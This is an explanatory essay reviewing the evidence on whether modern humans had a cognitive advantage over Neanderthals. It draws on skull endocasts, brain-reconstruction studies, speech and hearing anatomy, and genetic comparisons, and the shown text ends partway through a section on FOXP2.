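# Did modern humans have a cognitive advantage over Neanderthals?

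## Who the Neanderthals were and what a cognitive advantage would mean

Neanderthals were a human population, closely related to everyone alive today, that lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. They were stocky and heavy-browed, hunted large animals, used fire and made stone tools. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, evolved in Africa over much the same period. Within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe, Neanderthals had disappeared as a distinct population, though a little of their DNA survives in living people. Researchers call this the replacement. Many have explained it by supposing that modern humans were more intelligent, but this is still disputed.

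### Dates, range and ancestry

Neanderthals are named after the Neander Valley in Germany, where quarry workers found a skeleton in 1856. Nowell (2023), in *Rethinking Neandertals*, traces their range from northwestern Europe through the Levant and Central Asia to southern Siberia. Their origin is hard to date precisely because their features appeared piecemeal. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, put it at 430,000 years ago or somewhat earlier.

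The ancestors of Neanderthals and of modern humans split long before that. Nowell dates their last common ancestor to 770,000 to 550,000 years ago. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, uses a newer estimate of 825,000 to 694,000 years. The separation was never complete, however. Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA (inherited from the mother) and Neanderthal Y chromosomes both split from the modern human versions less than 500,000 years ago, which is too recent if the populations had stopped interbreeding after they separated. The usual explanation is that people from the modern human line bred with the ancestors of Neanderthals some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago and left them about 5 percent of their genome. Reich goes further and proposes that the Neanderthals formed when a population from the modern human line expanded and absorbed the genes of local people. Reich's simulations show that this could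 have happened, but not that it did. On either account, the two populations' brains had several hundred thousand years to diverge, with some interbreeding during that time.

Neanderthal braincases were shaped differently from ours and were slightly bigger on average, as Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) note in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*. So brain size can't be the basis for claiming that modern humans had a cognitive advantage.

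Modern humans were in Europe by about 47,000 years ago, and a single milk tooth from Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France may put them there around 54,000 years ago. It is harder to establish how long they shared any one region with Neanderthals, because excavators almost never find the first or last member of a population. In *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022) used the spacing between dated finds to estimate how far the true start and end dates lay beyond the oldest and youngest known finds. They estimated an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. The lower part of that range, up to about 2,200 years, is based on dated Neanderthal bones from France and Belgium. The upper part assumes that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, a tool industry from the period when modern humans were replacing them,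 but archaeologists still disagree about who made it.

The two populations also interbred. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* dates the start to roughly 50,500 years ago and puts the Neanderthal share of genomes at about 1.7 percent in Europeans, 1.8 percent in Asians and 0.5 percent in Africans. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* lists previous estimates ranging from 86,000 to 37,000 years ago. Some early modern humans from Romania and Bulgaria had Neanderthal ancestors fewer than ten generations back, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France.

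Archaeologists assign most Neanderthal sites to the Middle Palaeolithic, a stone-tool period that ran from roughly 300,000 to 40,000 years ago. The Upper Palaeolithic followed it in Europe, with long blades, bone tools, figurines and painted caves, mostly made by modern humans. But the periods don't correspond to species. Modern humans in Africa spent a very long time using the same toolmaking technique as Neanderthals, the Levallois method, in which the toolmaker prepares a block of stone so that a flake struck from it will have a planned shape.

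### Four hypotheses

Cognitive capacity means what the members of a population could learn or do, given the right upbringing and circumstances. This is different from what they actually did. A child who grows up without books will not read, whether or not she could have learned.

People often confuse several claims when they say that modern humans had a cognitive advantage. One is that the inborn gap was large, and Neanderthals lacked some faculty, such as full language or long-range planning, that no upbringing would have supplied. A much weaker claim is that the inborn gap was small, with most Neanderthals inside the ordinary modern range but a slightly lower average. There may also have been no inborn gap, and modern humans could have had an advantage because they had accumulated more know-how or because there were more of them. Finally, there may have been a gap, in either direction,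 that we cannot detect from bones, DNA and stone tools.

| Hypothesis | Skulls | Genes | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large inborn gap | Brain differences well beyond those between living populations | Variants with strong effects on the brain, carried by nearly everyone today and absent in Neanderthals | Whole kinds of behaviour missing at Neanderthal sites and present at modern human sites of the same date |
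| Small inborn gap | Slight average differences with heavy overlap | Many variants of weak effect, or a few of moderate effect, that on balance favour modern humans | The same kinds of object in both populations, perhaps rarer among Neanderthals |
| No inborn gap, but a difference in culture or numbers | Differences of shape with no bearing on ability | No net difference in ability; possibly signs of small, isolated groups | Differences that follow population size and contact, so that isolated modern humans leave much the same remains as Neanderthals |
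| A gap the evidence cannot detect | Too few skulls, or too loose a link between shape and ability, to decide | Differences whose effects nobody can estimate | Remains that fit either reading |

The large gap is the easiest of these to test. If Neanderthals could not use symbols (things that stand for something else by shared convention), one secure case of Neanderthal symbol use would disprove the claim. A small gap is harder to test because, even if Neanderthals' average ability was slightly lower, many of them could still have made anything their neighbours made. A shortage of such objects could equally result from sparse populations or poor preservation. Finds that refute only the large gap are often reported as showing that there was no gap.

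Genetic evidence on population size needs similar care. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each genome consisted of stretches where both copies of the DNA are identical, which happens when parents are related. The share was 14 to 24 percent in four Neanderthals and 1 to 6 percent in early modern humans. They concluded that Neanderthals lived in smaller groups, especially in Siberia. But the Belgian and French Neanderthals that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied do not show the same signs of mating between close relatives, and harmful mutations had not built up in them over time. The Siberian groups, at the far edge of the range, are therefore a poor guide to the whole population. Even a clear difference in population size would not settle whether Neanderthals were innately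 less able, since a population can be both smaller and slightly less able.

### Measuring a gap in standard deviations

Researchers usually measure the gap between two groups by dividing the difference between their averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the members of a group spread around their own average. The result is called an effect size.

Height can illustrate effect size. Among men in one country, the standard deviation is about 7 centimetres. Suppose the men of one town average 14 centimetres taller than the men of another, a difference any visitor would notice. The effect size is 2 standard deviations (2 SD). If heights follow a bell curve, a man picked at random from the taller town will be taller than a man picked at random from the other about 92 times in 100. If the towns differ by only 1 centimetre, the effect size is 0.14 SD and the figure falls to 54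 times in 100, barely better than a coin toss. Schoenemann and colleagues infer from skulls a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 SD.

A surveyor would have to measure about 800 men in each town to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.14 SD, and at most a few dozen well-preserved Neanderthal braincases exist. The gap also makes a larger proportional difference at the extremes than in the middle. Men at least 14 centimetres taller than the shorter town's average make up 2.3 percent of that town and 3.1 percent of the other, about a third more. If a group's fortunes depended on its few most inventive members, a modest difference in averages might matter more than the coin-toss figure suggests.

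An effect size doesn't indicate what caused a difference. It would be the same whether the shorter town had different genes or worse food.

### How opinion has moved

The geologist William King named *Homo neanderthalensis* in 1864. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* (Peeters and Zwart, 2020) recounts that King thought the brain large enough for the genus *Homo* but took its ape-like shape as a sign of a mind as dark as a chimpanzee's. Shortly before the First World War, the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule established the popular image of Neanderthals as brutes with his description of a nearly complete skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints. The skeleton belonged to an old man, and Scientific American's *Reading Neandertal Minds* explains that scholars of the time mistook his age-related deformities for signs of a degenerate, subhuman creature.

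A more careful version of the contrast, called the "human revolution", took hold in the 1980s and 1990s. Paul Mellars, Chris Stringer and others thought a new way of behaving, later called behavioural modernity, arrived with the Upper Palaeolithic. Richard Klein attributed it to a genetic change in the brain. Early genetic evidence seemed to support the contrast, since the first Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, published in 1997, showed no trace of interbreeding.

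Both supports weakened after 2000. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the supposedly revolutionary behaviours had built up gradually in Africa. The Neanderthal nuclear genome published in 2010 showed that Neanderthals and modern humans had interbred, and excavators kept reporting pigments, ornaments and cord from Neanderthal sites. Stringer, who had once seen a major gulf in behaviour, later said that the gap had narrowed but not closed.

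Peeters and Zwart think that many researchers still assume that because modern humans survived, they must have been better at something. In their best example, some authors held that Neanderthals died out because they could not switch foods when conditions changed. When tooth wear suggested that Neanderthals did switch foods and that modern humans kept to a steadier diet, other authors attributed the steadier diet to superior technology. The criticism is fair, since survival alone doesn't prove greater intelligence, but modern humans may still have had a cognitive advantage.

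Klein remains the best-known defender of a large inborn gap. Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge, who propose that Neanderthals had a more limited working memory, and the geneticist Alysson Muotri also argue for inborn differences that mattered to some degree. Naomichi Ogihara holds that a very small gap could have mattered over many generations, according to Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*. Stringer's current position is probably closest to Ogihara's. Paola Villa, Wil Roebroeks and David Frayer reject the idea that Neanderthals were inferior. Schoenemann favours explanations based on population size, interbreeding and perhaps culture, but allows that a very subtle gap may have existed. John Hawks is the clearest sceptic about the genetic evidence. He argues that because researchers barely know how genes shape thought in living people,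 they can infer almost nothing about thought in Neanderthals.

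## Skulls, reconstructed brains and speech anatomy

No Neanderthal brain survives, but braincases often do. A growing brain presses against the surrounding bone and leaves a rough impression of its outer surface inside the skull. Researchers model this surface by filling the cavity with casting material or by scanning the skull and extracting the cavity's shape by computer. The model is called an endocast, and nearly every argument about Neanderthal intelligence based on anatomy begins with one.

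### What an endocast records

Brain size is the most reliable measurement researchers can get from an endocast. De Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues explain in *From fossils to mind* (2023) that endocasts can also show the brain's overall shape, differences between its left and right sides, the tracks of blood vessels, and some of the folds of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. The folds are faint because fluid, membranes and blood vessels lie between an adult brain and the bone. The cerebellum, a smaller structure under the back of the cerebrum, has much finer folds that leave no imprint.

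Even brain size is less certain than it sounds, because most fossil skulls are broken and researchers have to fill the gaps before measuring. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the example of a skull from Ngawi in Java. One team measured its volume as 870 millilitres by immersing a cast in water, and another got 959 from a scan, about 10 percent more. Tattersall and his colleagues think the condition of the skull usually matters more than the choice of method.

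Fossil skulls don't show what lay beneath the brain's surface, including how the brain cells connected, what types there were, how densely they were packed and which genes were active in them. Volume is a poor substitute for this information, and two brains with the same outline could work quite differently. In living people, according to de Sousa and colleagues, the cerebellum contains roughly 80 percent of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10 percent of its energy. The cerebral cortex has about 20 percent of the neurons and uses nearly 60 percent of the energy, because many of its cells are large and branching, with many connections.

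Total brain size doesn't favour modern humans much. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,415 millilitres for 25 Neanderthals and 1,330 for living people. The modern humans of the last ice ages, who were the Neanderthals' contemporaries, had larger brains than either, averaging 1,499 millilitres in 29 skulls. Their range of 1,285 to 1,775 millilitres largely overlaps the Neanderthals' range of 1,172 to 1,740. Because modern human brains have shrunk since then, Tattersall and colleagues conclude that modern thinking came from a new way of handling information, probably connected with language, and not from a larger brain.

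### Round and elongated braincases

Seen from the side, a Neanderthal braincase is long and low, while ours is closer to a globe. *Functional craniology and brain evolution* attributes most of the difference to the parietal bones, which form the top and sides of the skull towards the back and bulge in living people. Our skulls are also taller at the front and rounder at the back, where they hold a large, bulging cerebellum.

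The round shape develops very early in life. *The shape of the human language-ready brain*, a review, describes a comparison of human and chimpanzee braincases at different ages. In humans, but not in chimpanzees, the parietal and cerebellar regions expand relative to the rest during the first year after birth. The brain grows fast at that age and largely determines the skull's shape, so the rounding probably reflects something about the brain itself.

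Philipp Gunz, Simon Neubauer and colleagues argued in 2010 that Neanderthal infants did not go through the phase in which modern human braincases become rounder. In their reconstruction, newborns of both populations had similarly elongated braincases, and the shapes diverged during the first year. Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues concluded in 2016 that development after birth was similar in both populations. The dispute is hard to settle because very few infant skulls are available and all of them need reconstruction. If Gunz and colleagues are right, Neanderthal brains grew differently at a time when infants are forming connections between brain cells very rapidly. Those connections might then have differed too, though an endocast can't confirm that.

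The round braincase evolved late within our own species, which makes it harder to interpret. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) scanned 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brain size had reached the present-day range by 300,000 years ago, whereas brain shape changed gradually after that. The earliest members of our species had modern-looking faces and teeth but an elongated, more archaic-looking braincase, like that of Neanderthals, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) dates the fully round form to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That range is wide because the sample has no skulls between four that are 120,000 to 115,000 years old and one that is about 36,000 years old.

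For most of the time that the two populations existed, both had elongated braincases. If a round brain gave people some new ability, neither Neanderthals nor early modern humans had it. This is compatible with the cognitive explanation, because the rounding was complete, or nearly so, around the time modern humans spread into Europe. The timing is suggestive, but the rounding could have finished at any point in a 65,000-year period, so it could also have coincided with many other events.

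### Large eyes and small groups

In 2013, Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued that two brains of the same size may be used for different things. According to the Royal Society's *Neanderthal brains focussed on vision and movement*, they compared the skulls of 32 modern humans and 13 Neanderthals. The skulls were between 27,000 and 75,000 years old and came mostly from Europe and the Near East. In a subset of these fossils, the Neanderthals had significantly larger eye sockets.

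Pearce and colleagues reasoned that Neanderthals' larger eye sockets held larger eyes, which need more brain tissue to process what they see. Neanderthals were also heavier, and a heavier body needs more brain tissue to control it. After the researchers adjusted brain volume for eye and body size, Neanderthals had less brain left over than modern humans. Dunbar had earlier found that primate species with a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the cerebrum) tend to live in larger groups. Pearce and colleagues therefore proposed that Neanderthals could not maintain as many relationships. They would have had fewer distant friends to turn to in a bad year and fewer people to learn new techniques from.

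Critics disputed several of these steps. The anthropologist Trenton Holliday noted in National Geographic that Neanderthals had large faces and cold-adapted bodies. Their eye sockets may be big simply because their faces were, and if they were heavy because they lived in the cold, it isn't clear how much brain tissue to deduct for the extra weight. Tattersall and colleagues object to such corrections more generally, because a fossil skull rarely comes with a known body weight and the result depends on which formula the researcher picks. The results can be odd even when body size is known. The extinct dwarf elephant of Sicily had a brain five to seven times as large as expected for its body, a ratio that equals or exceeds that of some members of the genus *Homo*.

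Traynor and colleagues (2015) tested whether eye socket size is linked to group size in 18 living primate species that are active by day. Species with larger eye sockets lived in larger groups, the opposite of what one might expect from the Neanderthal argument. Dunbar, Pearce and Stringer (2015), in their *Response to* Traynor and colleagues, complained of errors and misconceptions and stood by their claim. In their defence, I think a pattern across monkeys and apes with very different brain sizes need not hold between two human populations with nearly equal ones.

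 The same caution applies to their own argument, however, since Dunbar's link between neocortex and group size also comes from comparing species.

### Rebuilding a brain from a skull

*Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues, 2018) had the more ambitious aim of estimating the volumes of brain regions, including those whose borders leave no visible mark on the skull.

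Researchers began with scans of eight skulls, four Neanderthal and four early modern human, and repaired the missing parts by computer. They also used brain scans of 1,185 living people from three collections. In each scan they separated the brain tissue from the surrounding fluid, which gave them both the brain and the endocast, the shape of the skull's interior. They averaged these into one standard brain inside one standard endocast. They then calculated how the standard endocast would have to stretch and shrink to match each fossil endocast, and applied the same distortion to the standard brain. Each reconstruction was therefore the average brain of living people, warped to fit a fossil skull. The standard brain's regions were already labeled, so the researchers could measure the volume of each region in the reconstructions.

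The main finding concerned the cerebellum. Here are the volumes Kochiyama and colleagues published for each skull, with the ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum calculated from them.

| Skull | Population | Age (years) | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 50,000–70,000 | 1,304 | 182 | 0.140 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 47,000–56,000 | 1,159 | 140 | 0.121 |
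| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 43,000–45,000 | 1,268 | 166 | 0.131 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | undated | 912 | 106 | 0.116 |
| Qafzeh 9 | Modern human | 90,000–120,000 | 1,075 | 147 | 0.137 |
| Skhul 5 | Modern human | 100,000–135,000 | 1,053 | 146 | 0.139 |
| Mladeč 1 | Modern human | about 35,000 | 1,205 | 165 | 0.137 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | Modern human | about 32,000 | 1,208 | 156 | 0.129 |

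The average ratio was 0.127 for the Neanderthals, 0.135 for the early modern humans and 0.136 for living people. The Neanderthal cerebellum averaged 149 cc, the same as ours, so it was small only in relation to the rest of the brain.

The ratios of individual Neanderthals and modern humans overlap, despite the difference between the group averages. Amud 1, a Neanderthal, has the highest ratio of all eight skulls, and La Ferrassie 1, another Neanderthal, has a higher ratio than Cro-Magnon 1, a modern human. Much of the difference between the averages comes from the small, undated Neanderthal skull from Forbes' Quarry in Gibraltar. Without it, the Neanderthal average rises to 0.130 and the difference shrinks by about two fifths.

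Kochiyama and colleagues reported that the difference was statistically significant, but they estimated normal variation almost entirely from the 1,185 living people. That is reasonable if ancient populations varied as little as living ones. The four Neanderthals varied about twice as much, and a test that uses only the spread among the eight fossils gives a p-value of about 0.2, well short of significance. Kochiyama and colleagues checked their result by simulating thousands of fossil brains, but they again assumed that ancient populations varied as much as living people do.

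The repairs are another weakness. The team replaced the damaged base of the La Chapelle skull by warping the Forbes' Quarry skull onto it, then used the repaired skull to fill gaps in the other three Neanderthals. The cerebellum sits at the base of the braincase, so the four Neanderthals may be less independent of one another in the region that matters. The modern human skulls were in better condition, and the team filled their gaps using a modern human cranium.

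Kochiyama and colleagues tested the warping on living people, reconstructing each brain from its endocast alone and comparing it with the real one. The reconstructed surfaces were off by an average of 1.8 millimetres, and the accuracy for individual regions was above 88 percent everywhere except the sensorimotor region. They also rebuilt bonobo brains from chimpanzee brains, and the reverse, with an average error of 2.1 millimetres. This was a sensible test, since chimpanzees and bonobos separated longer ago than Neanderthals and modern humans did. However, it involved only eight chimpanzees and three bonobos, and the two apes have similar brain anatomy. Because the method always starts from a living human brain, it would miss any difference inside Neanderthal brains that didn't change their outline.

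Results for other regions were mixed. The occipital region, at the back of the brain, which processes vision, was relatively larger in Neanderthals than in early modern humans. This supports the anatomical half of Pearce's argument, but the genetic evidence is less straightforward. *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (National Geographic, 2026) reports that living people with one Neanderthal variant have smaller occipital lobes. The frontal lobes, which people usually associate with planning, did not differ in surface shape between Neanderthals and living people. The parietal regions were larger in living people than in Neanderthals, but no larger in early modern humans than in Neanderthals. This fits the idea that the braincase became rounder late in modern human evolution, and it makes parietal size a weak candidate for explaining why modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

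Kochiyama and colleagues also found that the right half of the Neanderthal cerebellum was smaller than the left. The right half connects mainly to the left side of the cerebrum, which handles much of language processing in most people, so they suggested a possible language difference. But they warned that a skull can become lopsided in the ground and that the finding needs confirmation from more fossils.

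### From the cerebellum to test scores

A smaller cerebellum matters to the argument only if cerebellum size is related to thinking. There is good evidence that people use the cerebellum for language, memory and attention as well as for coordinating movement. Its circuits consist of many copies of one simple unit. Kochiyama and colleagues reasoned that a larger cerebellum has more of these units and can therefore process more.

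To test this, the researchers used brain scans and test results from 1,095 Americans aged 22 to 36. After allowing for head size, age and sex, they looked for a relationship between the volume of the cerebellum and each test score. Volume was most strongly related to attention and inhibition (the ability to ignore a distraction or hold back a response). It was less strongly related to cognitive flexibility, understanding speech, producing speech, working memory and memory for events, and not significantly related to processing speed.

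In a sample of more than a thousand people, even a tiny relationship can be statistically significant. Converted into correlations, the significant results range from about 0.09 to 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even the strongest accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's scores. Some of that may not be a direct effect of the cerebellum, since good health in childhood, for instance, could improve both brain growth and test results.

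Kochiyama and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the difference in the cerebellum may have caused a critical difference in cognitive and social ability, limited the Neanderthals' capacity to innovate and driven their replacement by modern humans. The correlations they reported are too weak to support such a broad conclusion.

### Two living populations as a yardstick

Schoenemann and colleagues objected that nobody had asked how the differences between the fossil groups compared with those among living people. They used deformation mapping, the same kind of warping, to compare brain scans from two groups of living people, one in China and one in the United States. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* describes them as Han Chinese and Americans of European ancestry. In 9 of 13 brain regions, the average difference between the two living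 groups was larger than the difference Kochiyama and colleagues had reported between Neanderthals and early modern humans.

The living groups serve only as a reference for comparing anatomy, and the comparison supports no conclusions about the abilities of Chinese or American people. Average brain measurements can differ between groups for many reasons, including body size and childhood nutrition. A weak correlation between volume and test scores among individuals in one population also can't predict how two populations would compare. Schoenemann and colleagues rely on this point. ScienceAlert's *Brain scans reveal a surprise about Neanderthal intelligence* quotes their paper as arguing that if the Neanderthal differences count as "cognitively and evolutionarily relevant", then similar differences among living populations must count too. Researchers don't accept that conclusion about living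 populations, so they have no good reason to accept it about Neanderthals on the same evidence.

The small number of fossils strengthens this comparison in one respect. If two sets of four skulls were drawn at random from a single population, their averages would differ by about half a standard deviation in a typical region. Some of the reported difference between Neanderthals and modern humans is therefore probably noise. Large samples of living people contain much less noise, yet in most regions they differed from each other more than Neanderthals and modern humans did.

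Other features of the study weaken its case. Four of the 13 regions differed more between the fossil groups than between the living populations, and one of those four could matter more than the other nine. Every reconstructed fossil brain is also a stretched copy of a living person's brain, which probably makes Neanderthals look more like us than they were. Schoenemann and colleagues compared only two living populations, though they point out that others may differ even more, which would strengthen their case.

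### Why the predicted gap is so small

Schoenemann and colleagues got their figure of at most 0.14 SD by estimating the cognitive gap that the anatomy would predict if the 2018 study's reasoning were correct.

The figure is small because the calculation multiplies two numbers, one of which is tiny:

predicted cognitive gap = anatomical gap × correlation between anatomy and test score

The strongest correlation from Kochiyama and colleagues is 0.13. With that correlation, if two groups differ in cerebellum size by one standard deviation, which is a large anatomical difference, the formula predicts a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations in attention and inhibition. For memory of events, the correlation is about 0.09, so the predicted difference is about 0.09 standard deviations.

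The predicted cognitive gap depends somewhat on the anatomical measure used. The ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum was 0.008 higher in early modern humans than in Neanderthals, and its standard deviation among living people is 0.005. The anatomical gap is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations, and the predicted cognitive gap is about 0.2. This is only a rough check, because Kochiyama and colleagues correlated test scores with a slightly different measure, but it suggests that 0.14 is an approximate figure and not a hard ceiling.

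If the gap was 0.14 standard deviations and ability in both populations followed a bell curve with the same spread, the two curves would overlap by about 94 percent. A randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal 54 percent of the time, because 0.14 divided by the square root of 2 is 0.099, and about 54 percent of a standard bell curve lies below that value. The average Neanderthal would do better than about 44 percent of modern humans. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, the averages would be about 2 points apart. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations would give similar results, with an overlap of 92 percent and a 56 percent chance that the modern human scored higher.

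This is a prediction from the volumes of a few brain regions, not a measurement of how much the two populations differed. Those volumes explain almost none of the variation in ability even among living people. Endocasts don't show whatever explains the rest, such as connections, cell types, chemistry or upbringing. Neanderthals could have differed from modern humans in any of these by much more than 0.14 SD, and in either direction. The correlations also come from living people, and nobody knows whether they held in Neanderthals. Schoenemann and colleagues have removed the argument for a large gap based on skull shape, but they have not ruled out a large gap with some other basis.

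### Ogihara's reply

Naomichi Ogihara, a leading member of the 2018 team, responded in Scientific American in July 2026. Ogihara accepts that "genetic swamping" contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, meaning that they interbred with a much larger population until little of their own ancestry remained. But Ogihara still thinks a full explanation must include a difference in intelligence, even a minuscule one.

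This is a considerable retreat from a "critical difference" in ability, but it is reasonable, since small advantages add up when they persist. Schoenemann and colleagues reply, according to Live Science, that Neanderthals disappeared rather quickly once modern humans arrived, so it isn't clear that such a small difference had time to contribute. Djakovic and colleagues estimated that the two groups overlapped in France and northern Spain for 1,400 to 2,900 years, or about 50 to 110 generations. Whether that was long enough depends on how ability affected survival and how large each population was, and researchers can't determine either from skulls.

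Schoenemann allows for a very subtle difference, and Ogihara now defends one of about that size, so they disagree mainly about whether it had any effect. Schoenemann and colleagues go further than their data when they write that the evidence "strongly points to" population size and genetic swamping. Weakening the cognitive explanation doesn't rule out the others, but the brain scans don't directly support any of them.

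### Throats, ears and speech

If Neanderthals could not talk, the cognitive gap would have been large whatever the size of the cerebellum. The brain's surface gives little evidence about whether they could. Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe that people use to produce speech, leaves some trace on an endocast, and *A Brain for Speech* notes that Neanderthals and modern humans share a similar enlargement in part of this region. It is unclear how this enlargement affected the way their brains worked, so researchers have looked at the throat and the ear.

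In 1971 Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin reconstructed the vocal tract of the La Chapelle-aux-Saints Neanderthal without any throat bones to work from. They concluded that the larynx, or voice box, sat too high in the throat to produce the vowels in "see", "do" and "father". In 1983 excavators at Kebara Cave in Israel found a Neanderthal skeleton, about 60,000 years old, with an intact hyoid, a small U-shaped bone in the neck that anchors tongue muscles and supports the larynx. Baruch Arensburg and colleagues reported in 1989 that the Kebara hyoid was almost identical to a modern one. In 2013 Ruggero D'Anastasio and colleagues scanned the bone's internal structure, which responds to the forces muscles put on it during life, and found that this was modern too. They took this as a sign that Neanderthals used the bone much as we do.

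Lieberman correctly objected that the shape of a hyoid doesn't reveal how low it hung in the neck, but the position of the larynx now seems less important than it did in 1971. Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues filmed macaques with X-rays and reported in 2016 that the monkeys' throats could form a wide enough range of vowels for intelligible speech. They argued that macaques don't talk because their brains can't control their vocal tracts well enough. This greatly weakens Lieberman's objection, but it also makes the Kebara hyoid weaker evidence for speech, since a throat capable of speech doesn't prove that its owner spoke.

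In 2021, Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues studied Neanderthal hearing for evidence about speech. They used scans to model the outer and middle ears of Neanderthals, living people and much older fossil people from the Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who were close to the ancestors of Neanderthals. From the size and shape of the ear canal and the spaces behind the eardrum, they calculated how efficiently each ear transmitted sound at different frequencies. An ear that transmits a wider range of frequencies well allows a listener to tell more speech sounds apart. The Neanderthal range was about as wide as ours and wider than that of the Sima de los Huesos people. Neanderthals' extra sensitivity compared with the Sima people was at higher frequencies, which are important for recognising consonants.

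Conde-Valverde and colleagues suggested that Neanderthal hearing had evolved together with more complex vocal communication, because it had changed since the Sima de los Huesos people. I think this is better evidence than the hyoid, since the change is in the direction that speech would favour.

Still, sharper hearing at those frequencies could have had other uses, and ScienceAlert rightly cautions that human-like speech is very hard to establish from a few bones around the ear.

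Throat and ear anatomy cannot show whether Neanderthals had syntax, the rules that make "the bear chased the hunter" mean something different from "the hunter chased the bear". Parrots can reproduce human words without using those rules, and deaf people who sign use full syntax without speech or hearing. Nor does telling speech sounds apart require language. In the 1970s, Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to distinguish "d" from "t", and the animals placed the boundary between the two sounds almost where English speakers do. The Neanderthals' throats and ears, like their version of the speech-related gene FOXP2, make it hard to argue that they were physically unable to talk. But this evidence is equally compatible with sentences as complex as ours and with a few words strung together at a time.

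## Genetic differences that affect the brain

Some brain differences that leave no mark on a skull have genetic causes. Geneticists now have high-quality genomes from three Neanderthals and one Denisovan, a member of a related population in Asia. They can compare these letter by letter with the genomes of living people.

### How the genomes differ

Geneticists look for positions where nearly everyone alive has one DNA letter, while Neanderthals, Denisovans and apes have another. Since apes share the Neanderthal letter, the change probably happened in the modern human lineage. *A Closer Look to the Evolution of Neurons in Humans and Apes* reports 31,380 such single-letter changes, plus 4,113 small insertions and deletions, shared by more than 99.8 percent of people. The genome has about 3 billion letters, so that is roughly one single-letter change per 100,000 letters.

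Only about 100 of the changes alter a protein. Cells use genes as instructions for building proteins from amino acids, and changing one letter of a gene can swap one amino acid for another. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* (Mora-Bermúdez and Huttner, 2022) reports about 30,000 changes outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. Many of these probably do nothing, but some regulate when, where and how much of a protein cells make. Researchers can read an amino acid swap directly from the genetic code, but the effect of a regulatory change is harder to find because it may occur in only one type of cell for a few weeks before birth.

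Laboratory work has concentrated on proteins, which may account for the smaller part of the genetic difference between modern humans and Neanderthals. Petr, Pääbo and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression*, found that after the two populations interbred, natural selection acted most strongly against Neanderthal DNA in regulatory regions. They suggest that the populations differed more in gene regulation than in proteins.

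Even the short list of protein changes has shrunk as geneticists have sequenced more people. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, searched the DNA of about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British health research database. They checked 37 positions where an earlier survey had found no living people with the Neanderthal-like DNA letter, and found carriers at 17 of them, 103 people in all. That leaves 20 positions, and they expect the true number to be even lower. Carriers were far more common among volunteers of African and East Asian descent than among Europeans, so some changes had looked universal mainly because geneticists had sampled too few people outside Europe.

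### What an organoid or an edited mouse can show

A brain organoid is a small clump of brain tissue grown in a laboratory from stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell. De Sousa and colleagues explain that the cells gather into clusters and organise themselves into precursor cells, which then produce various kinds of brain cell. Researchers can use CRISPR, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA, to change one letter back to the Neanderthal version in some of the stem cells and leave the others unedited. If the two sets of organoids then grow differently, the edited letter should be the reason.

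Researchers can also do the reverse experiment in mice, which have the same amino acid as Neanderthals at many of these positions. They can give the mice the modern human amino acid and look for changes in the brain or behaviour.

An organoid about a month old is comparable to fetal tissue, has no senses and learns nothing. It can show that a genetic change alters how precursor cells divide, but not what an adult with that change could do. *Dissecting that Neanderthal brain organoids Science pub* (2021), a critical commentary, adds that batches of organoids can turn out differently even when they start from the same cells. A single Neanderthal DNA letter may also have a different effect in an otherwise modern genome than it had in Neanderthals, who carried thousands of other Neanderthal variants.

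### FOXP2

FOXP2 became famous in 2001, when geneticists traced a severe speech disorder in a British family to a fault in this gene. The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues estimated that selection had spread the human version within the past 200,000 years, long after the Neanderthal line had separated from ours. For a time, FOXP2 looked like the kind of mutation Richard Klein had proposed.

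Later evidence undermined that interpretation. In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both amino acid changes in Neanderthals from El Sidrón in Spain. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses of more varied human genomes found no sign of recent selection on the changes. They probably arose before modern humans and Neanderthals split.

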